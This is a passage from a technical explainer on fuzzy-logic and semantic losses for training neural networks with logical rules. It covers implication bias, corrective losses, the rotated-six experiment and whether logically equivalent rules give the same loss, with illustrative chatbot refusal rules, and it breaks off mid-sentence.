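Van Krieken and colleagues connect this imbalance to the raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1945. A black raven seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. But "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe should count as evidence too. Fuzzy logic has a similar problem because "if raven then black" has a truth value of 1 for both a black raven and a white shoe. A network that has identified a thousand black ravens and one white raven should score much higher than one that has identified a thousand white shoes and one white raven, but both get the same score.

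The same comparison suggests that lowering the antecedent is usually the right repair. Non-black things that aren't ravens far outnumber ravens, so if a network reports a white raven, it has most likely mistaken something else for a raven. This imbalance is why training includes so many irrelevant cases, and also why the updates from those cases tend to be correct.

### When the antecedent disappears

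He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call the tendency to negate the "if" part *implication bias*. By their definition, a loss is biased if, for every value of a in some small range just above 0, there is a value of c at which lowering a still raises the rule's truth value. This condition is weak enough that Kleene-Dienes, Reichenbach, Łukasiewicz and Goguen all meet it. Of the five operators above, only the Gödel R-implication does not, because it never responds to a small change in a.

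He et al. showed the effect in a small experiment. The data were points in four clusters, each with its own colour and shape: blue circles, green squares, grey stars and red triangles. A network with one hidden layer had to predict both attributes, but its training labels covered only the shapes. They added a single rule with the Reichenbach operator, either "if blue then circle" or "if circle then blue". The network initially predicted the colours correctly, but after training with either rule, it no longer classified any point as blue.

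Most of the points were neither blue nor circular, so they satisfied the rule vacuously, and training on them kept lowering the truth value of its antecedent. With "if circle then blue", the network also got shapes wrong, even though it had shape labels, because the effect of these irrelevant points overrode the labelled data.

A larger test used additions written with four images standing for digits, such as 1 + 5 = 06. The rules were the hundred facts of single-digit addition, for instance "if the first digit is 5 and the second is 2, then the third is 0 and the fourth is 7". At most one rule has a true antecedent for any example, so at least 99 are irrelevant to it. In the hardest version, the images were small photographs from CIFAR-10, and each of its ten classes stood for a digit. The network had between one and eight labelled images per class.

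| Loss for the rules | Accuracy with 8 labels per class | Accuracy with 1 label per class |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Semantic loss | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Corrected, with a cutoff | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Corrected, by squaring | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Guessing would give 0.1. Semantic loss, which scores a rule by its probability, did much better than the fuzzy loss but worse than the two corrected versions of it.

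The 0.19 depends on the penalty as well as the Reichenbach operator. He et al. turn a truth value t into the loss 1 − log₂(1 + t). The size of its slope is 1.44 when the rule is completely false and 0.72 when it is completely true, so a case that already satisfies the rule still gets half the slope of a complete violation. With the more common −log t, the slope at t = 0.1 is ten times the slope at t = 1. Van Krieken et al. used −log t in their digit experiments, where the Reichenbach operator did better than training without rules.

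### Turning down the satisfied cases

He and colleagues propose three ways to correct the bias by reducing the influence of cases with a low loss. The first ignores every case whose loss is below a cutoff and averages the rest. The second averages the squares of the losses. The gradient of a squared loss is the original gradient multiplied by twice the loss, so it shrinks as the rule comes closer to being true. The third squares the losses below the cutoff and leaves those above it unchanged. On the CIFAR-10 additions, it scored a few points lower than the other two (0.81 to 0.83).

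In the same batch of 1,000 exchanges, if the loss is 1 minus the Reichenbach truth value, it is 0.049 for a harmless exchange and 0.42 for a violation. Squaring the loss reduces the push on "harmful" from 0.98 to about 0.10 for the harmless exchange, and from 0.7 to 0.59 for the violation. After the sigmoid, the harmless exchanges together still push about three times as hard as the violations, compared with 27 times without squaring. A cutoff of 0.1 would remove the harmless exchanges altogether.

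The cutoff did not need precise tuning. In a test with handwritten digits and an incomplete set of rules, accuracy dropped when the cutoff was as low as 0.001 but was nearly stable at higher settings, with a slight decline.

Giving satisfied cases less weight changes how much each exchange affects training, but not the ratio of the two gradients within an exchange. At a = 0.6 and c = 0.3, squaring the loss multiplies both gradients by 0.84. Training still lowers the harm estimate slightly faster than it raises the refusal, so a network can continue to correct real violations by underestimating harm.

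The benefit also depends on how much information the rules give the network. He and colleagues ran a second task with rules such as "if it is a shark, it is a fish" on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes grouped into twenty broader ones. With ten labelled images per class, accuracy was 45.2% without any rules, 44.5% with the fuzzy loss and 45.6% with the best corrected loss. With one label per class, the figures were 23.0%, 22.9% and 23.6%. A correct arithmetic rule identifies the wrong digit exactly, but knowing that something is a fish doesn't tell the network which fish it is. They also gave these rules a weight of only 0.002, compared with 0.7 for the additions, so the choice of loss could have little effect.

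They also tried Clark's completion, an older remedy from logic programming. It treats the listed rules as the only ways a conclusion can become true, which replaces "if" with "if and only if". For the chatbot, this would add "the reply refuses only if the request is harmful", which is false if the chatbot also has to refuse for other reasons, such as not having access to a file. In their digit experiments, completion became less accurate as they removed rules from the list, because the completed rules then contained errors.

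Using the adjustable mean for "for all" also reduces the push from satisfied cases. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that with p = 2 the push on the antecedent is zero at a = c = 0, whereas with the logarithm of the product it is 1. When they replaced that logarithm with the mean in their digit task, the consequents' share of the total push rose from 14% to 46%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 96.3% to 96.2%, so shifting the balance towards the consequent was not enough to improve the network.

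### Bending the formula

A correction can also go into the operator itself. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, a shorter companion to their main study, introduce *sigmoidal implications*. The idea is to pass the truth value I of an ordinary implication through an S-shaped curve:

σ_I = ( (1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(s · (I − ½)) − 1 ) / (e^(s/2) − 1)

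Here σ is the sigmoid function, and s controls how sharply the curve bends. The other terms stretch the result so that it still runs from 0 to 1. When s is close to 0, the curve is almost a straight line and the implication is unchanged.

With s = 9, the curve multiplies the original gradients by about 2.3 where the rule is half true, but by only 0.1 where it is completely true. The gradients from a harmless exchange at a = c = 0 therefore shrink to a tenth, while those from the exchange at a = 0.6 and c = 0.3 double. The curve also multiplies gradients by only 0.1 where the rule is completely false, which would be a serious fault if the curve were used alone. Van Krieken and colleagues combine it with the logarithm of the product, which restores strong gradients where the rule is completely false.

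In their first experiments, the sigmoidal version of Reichenbach reached 97.3% on the digit task, against 96.9% for the plain version. In the main study, both versions reached 96.3% with Adam, a widely used training algorithm. With plain gradient descent, the sigmoidal version again reached 97.3%, so its advantage depends on the training algorithm. The sigmoidal version is also still biased under He and colleagues' definition, because the S-curve reduces the push on a nearly false antecedent but never removes it.

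### The rotated six

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, designed an experiment in which the two repairs have visibly different results. They took a standard set of handwritten digits, removed the labels from every image of a 6, and gave the network a rule instead: if the image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network had many labelled 9s, so it could in principle recognise an upside-down 6 as a 9 and learn to identify 6s from the rule.

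Li and colleagues compared five existing ways of adding the rule to training. None of the resulting networks recognised a single 6. Each had instead learned not to classify the rotated image as a 9. Their overall accuracy was between 85.5% and 89.3%, slightly below the 89.4% of a network trained without the rule. This failure would not have been visible from how often the networks satisfied the rule. With semantic loss, the rule held for 97.0% of the sixes, every time because the antecedent was false. With Li and colleagues' own method, it held for 98.9%, and the network identified 97.7% of the sixes correctly.

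Their method adds *dual variables*, which record how each example satisfies the rule. They first rewrite the rule as "the rotated image is not a 9, or the image is a 6". Each option has a cost, which measures how far it is from being true, and a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The loss is then:

weight₁ · cost("not a 9") + weight₂ · cost("is a 6")

Training adjusts the weights along with the network, moving weight towards the option with the lower loss. Once the weights settle, all the weight is on that option, and the overall loss equals the smaller of the two losses. The Gödel "or" also takes the smaller loss, and it is single-passing. Unlike the Gödel "or", this method acts to reduce both losses as long as both weights are above zero, so the ordinary training data have time to influence which option ends up with the lower loss. In Li and colleagues' run, the weights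 for the sixes gradually moved to "is a 6".

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the dual variables, because the method also replaces the fixed weight on the rule with one that training adjusts as the violations shrink.

Takemura and Inoue later repeated the task with several methods, including this one, and got a very different result. For test images of a 6, the table shows how often the network did not classify the rotated image as a 9 and how often it recognised the 6. The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because both parts of an "or" can be true.

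| Method | Original study | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4 and 0.0 | 33.0 and 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 97.0 and 0.0 | 100.0 and 0.0 |
| DL2 | 91.3 and 0.0 | not tested |
| Logic Tensor Networks | not tested | 99.6 and 7.8 |
| Dual variables | 49.7 and 97.7 | 96.9 and 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | not tested | 35.0 and 97.7 |
| Matrix method | not tested | 77.7 and 92.3 |

In the later run, where Takemura and Inoue trained on 10,000 examples for five passes, dual variables led to the very failure they were meant to prevent. The method may need other settings, but a remedy this sensitive to the set-up is not dependable. The fuzzy Logic Tensor Network falsified the antecedent almost everywhere. The methods that learned the 6 were DeepStochLog, which builds on probabilistic grammars, and Takemura and Inoue's own matrix method.

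They attribute their success to a one-to-one link between the network's outputs and the statements in the rule, which pushes each statement towards a clear true or false. They acknowledge that this can't be the whole explanation, because NeurASP, another system with such links, recognised no sixes. The connective may also have contributed, because the matrix method uses the Łukasiewicz "and", with which a violated rule pushes the consequent up exactly as hard as it pushes the antecedent down. But the method did less well when the missing digit was 9, recognising 65.6% of the nines, while DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%.

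### Blocking the gradient

The most direct remedy is to stop the rule from changing the antecedent during training. The program still computes the rule's truth value from both the antecedent's truth value, a, and the consequent's, c, but treats a as a constant when it computes the gradients. With the Reichenbach operator, the gradient for the consequent is still a, so the rule raises the consequent more strongly when the antecedent's truth value is higher. The gradient for the antecedent is always zero, so when a = c = 0, both gradients are zero and the rule changes neither value.

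Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, with a system that learns to read the screens of simple grid games. From each image, a network estimates the truth of statements such as "the agent is in this cell" and "that cell is a wall". It has no labels for these statements and learns from the rules of the game and a few facts about each whole episode, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal.

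One rule is that if the agent moves right and stays in the same cell, the cell to its right is a wall. The agent's position is meant to be evidence about the wall. If training can lower the antecedent, however, the network can satisfy the rule everywhere by never detecting an agent in any cell. Andreoni and colleagues report that the network learned the statements poorly when they removed the block on lowering it. With the block and the product connectives, the network's readings were almost perfect, and only slightly worse in one of the two games when it had just 50 episodes to learn from. Removing an extra term that kept the system's estimates from settling at 0 or 1 too early was also harmful.

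### When lowering the antecedent is right

Van Krieken co-authored that system, but his earlier work reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the digit task from his main study, the rules included "if x and y are both zeros, they are the same digit" and "if x is a zero and y is the same digit, y is a zero". The correct labels of the unlabelled images were available for checking, so the study could measure how much of the push on the consequents went to statements that were true.

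| | Accuracy | Share of push on consequents | Correct part of that push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 50% | 7% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 95.7% | 8% | 82% |
| No rules | 95.2% | | |
| Goguen | 93.6% | 99% | 0% |
| Gödel R-implication | 90.5% | 100% | 5% |

The Gödel R-implication, which never lowers the antecedent's truth value, made the network perform worse than having no rules. The companion study had found almost the same network accuracy, 90.6%. About 95% of the operator's gradient went to raising the truth values of false statements, compared with 90% for guessing. Van Krieken and colleagues compare this operator with Łukasiewicz, whose formula has the same gradient on the consequent but also lowers the antecedent. They conclude that a rule needs its gradient on the antecedent.

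The two operators are hard to compare directly because these runs used the logarithm of the product for "for all", which divides each gradient by the rule's truth value, and the operators give the rule very different truth values. For example, when a = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the rule is almost certainly irrelevant. Łukasiewicz gives it a truth value of 0.91, and the push on the consequent is 1.1. The Gödel R-implication gives it 0.01, and the push is 100, which is a very strong push to raise a statement that the network rightly gives a low truth value. Reichenbach with a blocked antecedent would push with only 0.11. The 90.5% shows how much harm a rule can do when it raises consequents regardless of how doubtful its antecedent is, and Andreoni and colleagues' version doesn't do that.

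The companion study gives better evidence that lowering antecedents can be useful. When the network trained only on rules of the form "if x and y are both zeros, they are the same digit", it reached 95.6%, compared with 95.0% without rules. The network can learn from these rules that two images are not both zeros, but never that an image is a zero, because the digits are named only in the antecedents. Antecedents received 95% of the push. Training only on the rules with a digit in the consequent gave 95.2%. These gains are small, but they come from lowering antecedents, the same repair that did all the damage in the rotated-six experiment.

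The measured correctness of the antecedent pushes is weaker evidence, because two random images are rarely both zeros and most such pushes would be correct by chance. Reichenbach's figure was 98%, but van Krieken and colleagues calculate that only a figure above 99% would show with confidence that an operator does better than chance.

The digit and rotated-six tasks differ in where the network has independent evidence. In the digit task, the network also learned from labelled pairs of images to judge whether two digits are the same. When it was sure that two images differed, lowering the truth value of "both are zeros" passed reliable information back to the digit classifier. In the rotated-six task, the labels covered the 9 in the antecedent but not the 6 in the consequent, so lowering the antecedent replaced the network's only knowledge with an untrained output. Because a and c can have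 the same values in both tasks, no formula for "if-then" can produce the right change in both.

A developer can decide, for each rule, which predicate to treat as evidence. If a chatbot's harm estimates come from labelled examples and its refusals don't, blocking the gradient to "harmful" stops the rule from changing the more reliable predicate. The rule can then correct a violation only by raising the refusal value. If the network wrongly gives a harmless question about bleach a harm rating of 0.6, the rule will push the network towards refusing and can no longer lower that rating.

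## Do logically equivalent rules give the same loss?

In ordinary logic, a developer can rewrite a rule without changing what it requires, for example by splitting a long rule into two short ones. Software often rearranges rules too; the dual-variable method of Li and colleagues, for example, starts by turning every rule into an "and" of several "ors". With fuzzy connectives, such a rewrite can change both the loss and the gradients. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) explains that this happens because a fuzzy truth value depends on how a rule is written (its syntax), not on which cases satisfy it (its semantics). Semantic loss avoids this problem because it is based on the rule's exact probability.

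### Repeating a requirement

Suppose a network gives "the reply is polite" a truth value of 0.7. The value of "the reply is polite and the reply is polite" is still 0.7 under the Gödel "and", but 0.49 under the product and 0.4 under Łukasiewicz. The chatbot figures in this section are illustrative.

In these last two families, repeating a requirement implicitly changes its weight. With the logarithm of the product, stating a requirement twice doubles its gradient, as doubling its weight would. With the Łukasiewicz "and", the repeated requirement has a gradient of 2 when its value is above 0.5 and zero below that. Few developers would write the same predicate twice, but a long checklist could easily contain both "polite" and "courteous", which a network would score almost identically.

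The adjustable mean is idempotent, so "x and x" equals x, but repeating an item in a longer list can still change the result. For example, the plain average of politeness at 0.7 and accuracy at 0.9 is 0.8. Listing politeness twice lowers the average to 0.77 and raises politeness's share of the gradient from a half to two thirds. The minimum is the only "and" discussed so far that is unaffected by a repeated item in a longer list.

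In the logic that Flinkow and colleagues propose, values work like losses, so lower means truer, and "x and x" is higher than x by (log 2)/p. The setting p controls how closely this "and" approximates a maximum. At p = 5, which they used in their experiments, the difference is about 0.14. This constant difference doesn't affect the gradient when x stands alone, but if x appears twice beside an equally violated y, x gets two thirds of the gradient. Their logic also has a second "and", plain addition, for independent requirements.

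Splitting a rule can have the same effect as repeating part of it. Suppose the rule is "if the request is harmful, the reply refuses and explains why", and all three predicates are at 0.1 for a harmless exchange. With the Reichenbach implication and the product "and", this rule has a gradient of −0.99 on "harmful". If it is split into "if harmful, the reply refuses" and "if harmful, the reply explains why", each new rule has a gradient of −0.9. Training adds the losses of separate rules, so the total is −1.8, which nearly doubles the pressure to lower the harm estimate on a request the rule isn't about. Using the Gödel minimum for "and" with the Kleene-Dienes implication doesn't prevent this. The total still goes from −1 to −2, because the losses are added outside the connectives.

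### Rearranging a rule

"The reply is polite, and it cites a source or admits uncertainty" has the form "A and (B or C)". Ordinary logic allows this to be expanded into "(A and B) or (A and C)", a law called distributivity. If all three predicates are at 0.5, the two versions have these truth values:

| | A and (B or C) | (A and B) or (A and C) |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
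| Łukasiewicz | 0.5 | 0 |

The expanded version mentions A twice, and the product family treats the two mentions as separate predicates. This raises the value by abc(1 − a), which is zero when A is completely true or when A, B or C is completely false. The gradient on A is 0.75 in both versions, but expanding the rule raises the gradients on B and C from 0.25 to 0.375.

The effect is larger in the Łukasiewicz family. With all three predicates at 0.45, the short version gives each of them a gradient of 1. The expanded version gives them no gradient, because "A and B" and "A and C" both fall in the flat region. A developer who expanded the rule would therefore stop it from training the predicates at these values.

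Rewriting an if-then rule in an equivalent form can also change its loss. "If the request is harmful, the reply refuses" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if the reply does not refuse, the request is not harmful". All S-implications give the two the same value, but the Gödel and product R-implications do not. With "harmful" at 0.6 and "refuses" at 0.3, the Gödel R-implication gives the original rule a value of 0.3, and training raises only "refuses". It gives the contrapositive a value of 0.4, and training lowers only "harmful". So although this operator never lowers the antecedent of a rule as written, it lowers the harm estimate when the rule is written as its contrapositive.

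With the Goguen (product) implication, the gradient for "refuses" is twice as large in magnitude as the gradient for "harmful" under the original rule. Under the contrapositive, the gradient for "harmful" is larger, at 1.43 against 0.82 for "refuses".

### Rules with no content

"The reply is polite or it is not polite" is true of every reply, so it should have no effect on training. But when "polite" has a truth value of 0.5, the whole sentence has a value of 0.5 under Gödel, 0.75 under the product and 1 under Łukasiewicz. Only the Łukasiewicz family keeps the law of excluded middle, under which such sentences are always fully true.

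In the other two families, the rule pushes the network towards a definite answer. At 0.6, the gradient on "polite" is 1 under Gödel and 0.2 under the product, and at 0.4 the gradients have the same size but opposite sign. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) finds a similar difference between the three "ors" in rules that do have content. The Gödel and product versions favour definite choices. The Łukasiewicz version does not, but it has a different fault, in that training need not end at a solution where the rule holds with probability 1.

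No formula for "or" can satisfy both excluded middle and idempotence if "not A" has the value 1 − a, where a is the value of A. When a is 0.5, "not A" is also 0.5, so "A or not A" must have the same value as "A or A". Excluded middle requires that value to be 1, while idempotence requires it to be 0.5. Every fuzzy logic with this negation therefore gives different values to some pair of logically equivalent rules. This conflict is separate from the one between idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting, and it applies even to operators with no useful gradients.

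The table shows which rewrites are safe in each family, with 1 − a as the negation:

| Rewrite | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and A" to "A" | safe | changes | changes |
| "A and (B or C)" to "(A and B) or (A and C)" | safe | changes | changes |
| "A or not A" to "true" | changes | changes | safe |
| "not (A and B)" to "not A or not B" | safe | safe | safe |
| "if A and B, then C" to "if A, then if B then C" | safe | safe | safe |
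| "if A then C" to "if not C then not A", S-implication | safe | safe | safe |
| the same, R-implication | changes | changes | safe |

### Averaging over tautologies

A statement such as "A or not A", which is true whatever its parts are, is a tautology. Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, propose judging a fuzzy logic by how close it keeps tautologies to 1. They define the *consistency* of a tautology as its average truth value when each predicate ranges evenly over the values from 0 to 1. For "if A then A" with the Reichenbach implication, the truth value is 1 − a + a², and the average is:

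∫₀¹ (1 − a + a²) da = 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

They calculated this for a set of standard tautologies, including the axioms of a common proof system and laws from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Some of the results are:

| Tautology | Product, S-implication | Gödel, S-implication | Łukasiewicz | Product, R-implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or not P | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
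| If P, then if Q then P | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| If "not P" implies "not Q", then Q implies P | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 |
| P if and only if not not P | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| P if and only if (P and P) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Łukasiewicz and the product R-implication preserve the most tautologies, and the Gödel S-implication has the lowest scores in most rows. But these scores don't directly measure whether a rewrite changes the loss. In every column, "not not P" is 1 − (1 − p), which is exactly p, so adding or removing a double negation never changes a loss. Yet the two S-implication columns score 0.70 and 0.75 on that row. The Gödel "and" gives "P and P" exactly the value of P, but it scores 0.75 on the last row. These scores are below 1 because the tautologies contain an "if and only if", and an S-implication gives even "if P then P" a value below 1.

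With an R-implication, an "if and only if" is completely true exactly when its two sides have equal values, so a score of 1 shows that the rewrite leaves the value unchanged. The 0.50 for the product R-implication reflects a real difference between p and p².

Medina Grespan and colleagues call a formula *self-consistent* if "the formula holds if and only if it holds" has an average value of 1. They prove that every formula is self-consistent with an R-implication. With S-implications, the average for "A and B" is about 0.75 in both the Gödel and the product families.

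For the product family, they also show that the score approaches 1 as a conjunction gets longer, and conclude that a large dataset, treated as one long conjunction of facts, essentially implies itself. This result is largely due to vacuous satisfaction, because the product of many random numbers is close to 0 and "if false then false" is true. For ten predicates the average is 0.998, but if all ten have a value of 0.93, as they might late in training, their product is 0.48 and the formula's value is only 0.56.

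### Machine-checked laws

Claims about which laws a logic satisfies are easy to get slightly wrong, because each logic has its own scale, negation and special cases. Affeldt and colleagues therefore wrote the definitions and proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows). They use one language for rules and define a separate translation of it into numbers for each logic. The logics are Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz, Yager, DL2 and the one by Varnai and Dimarogonas.

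Their main algebraic result is that all of these logics except the one by Varnai and Dimarogonas form a *residuated lattice*, a structure that logicians use to study many non-classical logics. In a residuated lattice, order and grouping don't matter for "and", and "if-then" is the R-implication of that "and". The logic by Varnai and Dimarogonas doesn't qualify because grouping changes the result of its "and". It forms a residuated lattice only in the limit where its "and" becomes the minimum, and in that limit it loses shadow-lifting.

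A residuated lattice of this kind also satisfies a distributive law, but the law concerns the minimum and maximum. Each logic in this treatment has two "ands", the minimum and its own t-norm, so the law doesn't contradict the product and Łukasiewicz results at 0.5, which use the t-norm. A developer can make expansion safe by combining the product "and" with the maximum as "or". Both versions of the politeness rule then have a value of 0.25 when every truth value is 0.5. However, the maximum passes a gradient to only one option.

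Other laws hold in fewer of the logics. Repeating a requirement with a logic's own t-norm leaves its value unchanged only in the Gödel logic and in that limiting case. Double negation fails in the Gödel and product logics, where "not x" means "if x then false", so "not not 0.7" is 1. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, defined negation as 1 − x throughout, so double negation holds in all its fuzzy logics.

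The proofs that repetition matters require a statement whose value is neither 0 nor 1, and they use "1 = 2". Their fuzzy translation of "equals" depends on the relative difference between two numbers and gives this false statement a value of 2/3. Joining the statement to itself with "and" gives 4/9 under the product and 1/3 under Łukasiewicz.

A more serious problem is that Łukasiewicz logic is not sound. The 2024 version calls a logic *sound* if every rule that gets the value for "true" is true in ordinary logic. Łukasiewicz "or" adds the values of its two parts and caps the sum at 1, so "1 = 2 or 1 = 2" gets min(1, 2/3 + 2/3) = 1, the value for "true", even though it is false. The Gödel and product logics are sound.

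The formal proofs also exposed mistakes in earlier work by some of the same researchers, where the formulas for comparing numbers did not always stay between 0 and 1. Varnai and Dimarogonas had sketched a proof that their "and" has shadow-lifting, but only for the case where every part is satisfied. Affeldt and colleagues proved the case where the parts are violated, which matters most in training. A machine-checked proof shows what follows from the definitions, but it can't show that a definition suits its purpose, as the value of 2/3 for "1 = 2" illustrates.

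### Stronger rules should cost more

One rule *entails* another if every case that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The first rule is then at least as demanding, so it should never have the lower loss. For example, "the reply is polite and cites a source" entails "the reply cites a source", so its loss should be at least as high. Li and colleagues call this property *monotonicity* with respect to entailment. It also requires equivalent rules to have equal losses, because they entail each other.

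Many logics guarantee only that a loss of exactly 0 means the rule holds. Li and colleagues point out that training usually can't reach 0, because the rule competes with the ordinary training loss and the optimisation problem is not convex. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to DL2 in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*. A guarantee at 0 doesn't imply that lowering the loss from 0.3 to 0.2 brings the network closer to obeying the rule.

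DL2 can violate monotonicity by giving a weaker rule a higher loss, because it multiplies the losses of the two parts of an "or". If A has a loss of 2 and B has a loss of 3, "A or B" has a loss of 6, although it is easier to satisfy than A alone. The fuzzy families also break monotonicity. When A has a value of 0.5, Gödel logic gives the contradiction "A and not A" a value of 0.5. That is higher than the value of a predicate at 0.1, although the contradiction entails that predicate.

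Li and colleagues build their loss from conditions such as "this quantity is at most c", where the loss for each condition is the amount by which the quantity exceeds c. Once their dual variables have converged, the loss for an "and" is the largest loss among its parts, and the loss for an "or" is the smallest. They prove that one rule then entails another exactly when the first rule's loss is at least as high as the second's in every state of the network. The idea behind the proof is that the loss measures the distance to the nearest state that satisfies the rule. Every state that satisfies a stronger rule also satisfies the weaker one, so the nearest state that satisfies the stronger rule can't be closer.

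Their proof covers rules in which every condition is an upper limit. If a rule contains both a predicate and its negation, it sets an upper limit and a lower limit on the same quantity, and the guarantee can fail. Suppose a predicate counts as true at 0.5 or above, and a reply scores 0.45 for "cites a source" and 0.1 for "gives a date". The rule "it cites a source, and if it cites a source, it gives a date" has a loss of only 0.05, because "cites a source" counts as false at 0.45 and the if-then part therefore has zero loss. The equivalent rule "it cites a source and gives a date" has a loss of 0.4. Every if-then rule contains a negated predicate, so this gap affects many of the rules developers want to use.

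Capucci and colleagues instead let logical laws hold to a degree. Their logic, the theory behind the one Flinkow and colleagues tested, assigns each proof a numerical validity. The step from "A" to "A" has a validity of 1, while the step from "A or A" to "A" has a validity of 2^(−1/p), which is 0.5 at p = 1 and 0.87 at p = 5. On the loss scale, a validity of 2^(−1/p) corresponds to the constant (log 2)/p.

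For rules without "for all" or "there exists", they prove that a rule's loss is the negative logarithm of the degree to which the rule holds in their logic, so every value of the loss has a meaning, not just 0. Classically equivalent rules can still have different losses because they can hold to different degrees in this logic.

### Do the laws matter for learning?

Logical laws may not matter if the only goal is an accurate network. Van Krieken and colleagues got their largest improvements over training without rules from unusual combinations of operators that no longer satisfy the usual laws. Medina Grespan and colleagues had to replace the Łukasiewicz "and" with a plain sum before a network would train, because of the flat region, so they did not test exactly the logic that did best in their theory. But the product R-implication did well on both their tautologies and their training tasks,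 so a network can still learn when the logic keeps many of the laws.

These experiments compare operators on rules with a fixed wording. A developer who tunes the weight w for one wording also compensates for any hidden weights in it, so the broken logical laws may do little harm. That compensation is lost if someone later splits the rule, adds a near-duplicate or runs it through software that rearranges it. Retuning w may be enough to fix this with the product family, but with Łukasiewicz the change can move the rule into a flat region, where no weight can restore the gradient.

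## Does computing the rule's exact probability remove these differences?

Instead of choosing connectives, a developer can treat the network's outputs as probabilities and train on the probability that the whole rule is true. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced this method and called the result *semantic loss*. It considers every way of making the predicates exactly true or false, adds up the probabilities of the assignments that satisfy the rule, and takes the negative logarithm:

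L = −log Σ (over satisfying assignments) [ Π pᵢ (predicates that are true) · Π (1 − pᵢ) (predicates that are false) ]

Every assignment in the sum makes each variable either fully true or fully false. All the fuzzy families give the same results for those values, so the choice of connective makes no difference.

### Exactly one of three

Suppose a reply must do exactly one of three things: comply, refuse or ask for clarification. The network gives these predicates 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 (the chatbot figures are illustrative). Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy the rule:

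| Comply | Refuse | Ask | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| false | true | false | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
| false | false | true | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |

The rule's probability is 0.488, and the loss is −log 0.488, or about 0.72. The probability has a gradient of 0.18 on "comply", −0.24 on "refuse" and −0.26 on "ask". Training therefore strengthens "comply", which is already ahead, although nothing in the rule favours it.

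With fuzzy connectives, the result would depend on how the rule is worded. "At least one of the three, and no two together" has a truth value of 0.53 with the product connectives and 1 with Łukasiewicz. "Only the first, or only the second, or only the third" means the same thing, but its truth values are 0.43 and 0.1, respectively.

Xu and colleagues applied the same kind of rule, that every image belongs to exactly one class, to image classification with few labels. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, the rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty on unconfident answers reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from making the network's answers more confident.

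They also tried Łukasiewicz connectives with two wordings of the rule, but neither gave the network a usable signal. Their appendix misprints one wording as "exactly two". The other, "at least one, and no two together", fails because when a softmax makes the class values add up to 1, the Łukasiewicz connectives make the rule completely true even if all ten digits have a value of 0.1.

In a harder test, a network had to mark the edges of the shortest path through a small grid. With semantic loss, 70% of outputs formed a valid path, up from 7%, and 29% were entirely correct, up from 6%. Accuracy on individual edges fell from 86% to 83%.

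### Where the formula comes from

Xu and colleagues derive semantic loss from axioms. A rule that is always true has zero loss, and a rule never has a lower loss than another rule it entails. For a single predicate, the loss is proportional to cross-entropy, −log p. If two rules share no predicates, the loss for both together is the sum of their losses. Renaming the predicates, or swapping true and false throughout, does not change the loss.

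These axioms fix the loss for any complete assignment. For "comply, and neither refuse nor ask", the loss is −log 0.6 − log 0.7 − log 0.8, which equals −log 0.336. Under one more axiom, when two rules can't both be true, e^(−loss) for "one or the other" is the sum of e^(−loss) for each. Any rule is equivalent to an "or" of the assignments that satisfy it, and no two assignments can hold at once, so e^(−loss) for the rule is the sum of the three values in the table, 0.488. The axioms therefore determine the formula up to a constant factor.

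The axiom about incompatible rules makes e^(−loss) behave like a probability, and the axiom about separate rules treats the predicates as independent. Only one loss satisfies both axioms, but the proof doesn't show that this loss trains a network better than others do.

### Which rewrites become safe

Semantic loss depends only on which assignments satisfy a rule, so logically equivalent rules have the same loss. If "polite" has a probability of 0.7, so does "polite and polite". The two versions of "polite, and cites a source or admits uncertainty" scored 0.375 and 0.4375 under the product connectives, but both have a probability of 0.375. "Polite or not polite" always has a probability of 1, so it has no gradient.

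Probability satisfies both excluded middle and idempotence, but no fuzzy logic with 1 − a as its negation can satisfy both. When A has a probability of 0.5, "A or A" has a probability of 0.5 (idempotence) and "A or not A" has a probability of 1 (excluded middle). The results differ because the probability of an "or" depends on how its parts are related as well as on their individual probabilities.

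The guarantee applies only within one formula. If a developer splits "if harmful, the reply refuses and explains why" into two rules and adds their semantic losses, the push to lower "harmful" rises from 1.10 to 1.98 when all three predicates are at 0.1. Near-duplicate predicates also remain a problem, because the calculation treats "polite" and "courteous" as independent and gives their conjunction 0.49 when each is at 0.7.

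### The pull on the antecedent remains

Three assignments satisfy "if harmful, then refuses". The request can be harmless without a refusal, harmless with a refusal, or harmful with a refusal. Their probabilities are (1 − a)(1 − c), (1 − a)c and ac, which add up to:

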